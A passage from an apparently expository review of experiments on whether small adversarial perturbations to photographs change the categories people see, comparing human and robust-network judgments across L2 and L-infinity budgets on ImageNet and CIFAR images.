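| Largest perturbation within L-infinity 8/255 | 12.2 | 8 | 9% |
| 90% of answers changed, 60% steered | 30 | 20 | 23% |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | 130 | 85 | 100% |

The figure of 9 is approximate because Gaziv and colleagues interpolated between the budgets they tested, and the same ranking includes values beyond the range they say they searched. The figure of 30 is more reliable. It is ten times the example budget of 3 but less than a quarter of the distance between two typical photographs.

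The forced choice affects how much we can infer from this about the human-label distance. People had no way to answer "none of these", so some of the 90% may be pictures they could no longer recognise as anything. The 60% is better evidence, since spoiling a picture would not by itself lead people to one particular category. Still, when the search started from pure static, people picked the intended category 70% of the time, although Gaziv and colleagues say the pictures often looked unconvincing for some targets.

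Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) had already warned about this problem in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and much of that agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. When they controlled for the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell to near chance. Their work predates these perturbations, and 60% across eight alternative targets is a lot to attribute to guessing. But a test with free naming, or with an option to give no label, would be more conclusive.

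Each photograph also had eight possible targets, and moving people's answers to any one of them is enough to bound its human-label distance. The share of photographs that could be moved into at least one other category is therefore probably higher than 60%. Gaziv and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because perturbations made with a network that resembled human vision more closely might change people's answers more often, or at smaller norms. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a similar robust network.

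### Small biases and visible changes

Other experiments found effects on people at much smaller budgets, but most of these effects are biases in a choice. The earliest experiment, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), needed a fairly large L-infinity budget of 32/255 and a viewing time of only about 63 to 71 milliseconds. The researchers attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurred the picture much as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture briefly, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

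Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones. Perturbations can also lower accuracy just by adding noise, so as a control the researchers flipped each one upside down before adding it to the same photograph. Twenty-two of the 35 were less accurate with the unflipped perturbations than with the flipped ones. In another test, with a budget of 40/255, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the intended class more often than chance in all three pairs of classes.

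*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the first effect, apparently from the same sessions, since the numbers of participants match. Errors were 4 to 9 percentage points more common with the perturbation than with the flipped control. With unlimited time, people misclassified 13.5% of perturbed cats and dogs and 8.9% of the controls. Perturbations made with these networks at a budget of 32/255 therefore left most labels unchanged, although the same budget can change a CIFAR-10 picture's class when a robust network guides the search.

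Veerabadran and colleagues then reduced the budget to between 2/255 and 16/255 and removed the time limit. People saw two versions of one photograph side by side, for example of an omelette, and had to say which looked more like a cat. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. Both versions showed the same omelette, so people could not choose between them based on the picture's obvious content.

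At 2/255, 52% of people's choices were for the version that the networks favoured, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that version 85% of the time. In three such experiments, each with nearly 400 people, the average bias over all four budgets was between 3 and 7 percentage points. People's preference between the same two pictures reversed when they were asked about the other class, so they were not just choosing the cleaner picture.

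A 52% preference is very weak. If how cat-like a picture looks varies randomly from one look to the next, this preference corresponds to a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations. Some people may have paid little attention, which would hide part of the effect, but nobody mistook the omelette for a cat. People made relatively few errors, even at 16/255, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures. The experiments show that human vision responds slightly to the same patterns as networks do, but not that the human-label distance is as small as 2/255.

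Pictures that are already ambiguous are an exception. Elsayed and colleagues show a photograph of a cat that looks somewhat like a dog, and say that a perturbation of 8/255 makes it look more like a dog, even when viewed for a long time. They left it out of the experiment because it was not typical. Such a picture would score high on label uncertainty, which measures how much people disagree about a clean image.

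People can also notice a perturbation without changing their minds about what the picture shows. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, detected most perturbations from 4/255 upwards, and were right more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The survey probably made detection easier than it would be in ordinary life, because people could compare one clean and four altered versions of every photograph. Anyone who answered "altered" every time would also have caught all the perturbations. But guessing would not easily explain why detection rose so sharply with the budget. At 224 by 224 pixels, then, people who look for an 8/255 perturbation can usually see it, although the picture still shows a bird.

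### Robust networks as guides to human categories

Gaziv and colleagues' method depends on robust networks having learned something close to people's categories. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four ImageNet networks trained to withstand an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They searched for image-generator inputs that produced pictures two of the networks would confidently put in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a total of 1,008 pictures. No norm budget applied, because the pictures were not perturbed photographs.

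People largely agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while the networks' answers predicted it 49% to 51% of the time. The design made the second result nearly inevitable. Whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed, so the four networks had to average 50%. The result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

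Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. On average they matched a person's answer 67% of the time, while two people matched each other 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which robust networks disagree, so the gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs. The gap still means that a search using a robust network can miss a nearby picture that people would put in another category, or find one that they would not.

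### Which budgets leave people's labels alone

For photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual budgets seem too small to make people's labels unstable. No perturbation within 4/255 has an L2 norm above 6.1, and the strongest perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues found needed a norm of about 9 to steer even a tenth of answers. An L2 budget of 3 leaves a wider margin. At a norm of 30, people's labels are plainly unstable. Nobody has proved that labels are stable within the usual budgets, since every result comes from a search that might have missed a smaller perturbation that changes them. Dai and Gifford's limit for a human labeller doesn't settle the question, because it need not apply to photographs.

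CIFAR-10 images are so small that attacks at 8/255 already affect what people see in some of them. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of the attacked test images invalid. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-100, where successful attacks at 8/255 on a classifier that combines several resolutions "not infrequently" changed what people saw in the same direction as the classifier's answer. This was an informal observation, not a controlled trial. By 25/255, the category people see changes reliably. None of these studies tested people at the L2 budget of 0.5, although it gives the same mean squared distortion as a norm of 3.5 on the larger photographs, where people's answers hardly change.

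These results give some support to the view that human categories lie close together in pixel distance, much closer than the images in a dataset do. Most of Gaziv and colleagues' photographs seem to lie within a distance of 30 of a picture that people would put in another category, although two typical photographs are 130 apart. High robust accuracy at a norm of 30 would therefore be a defect, because the classifier would give many of those pictures the original photograph's label.

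The distance roughly matches one of the theoretical limits. A norm of 30 at this size has the same mean squared distortion as a norm of 4.3 on a CIFAR-10 image, which is close to the limit of about 2.8 given by the generator theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. The match may be a coincidence, since the datasets and the shares of images differ, but people do not appear to be an exception to that theorem.

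The same numbers are evidence against the stronger claim that classifiers must fail at the budgets researchers use. For large photographs, most people's answers change only at ten times an L2 budget of 3, and the first clear signs that perturbations steer people's answers appear at three times that budget. A classifier that changed its answers only where people do would lose little robust accuracy at a norm of 3, but it would lose several points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.
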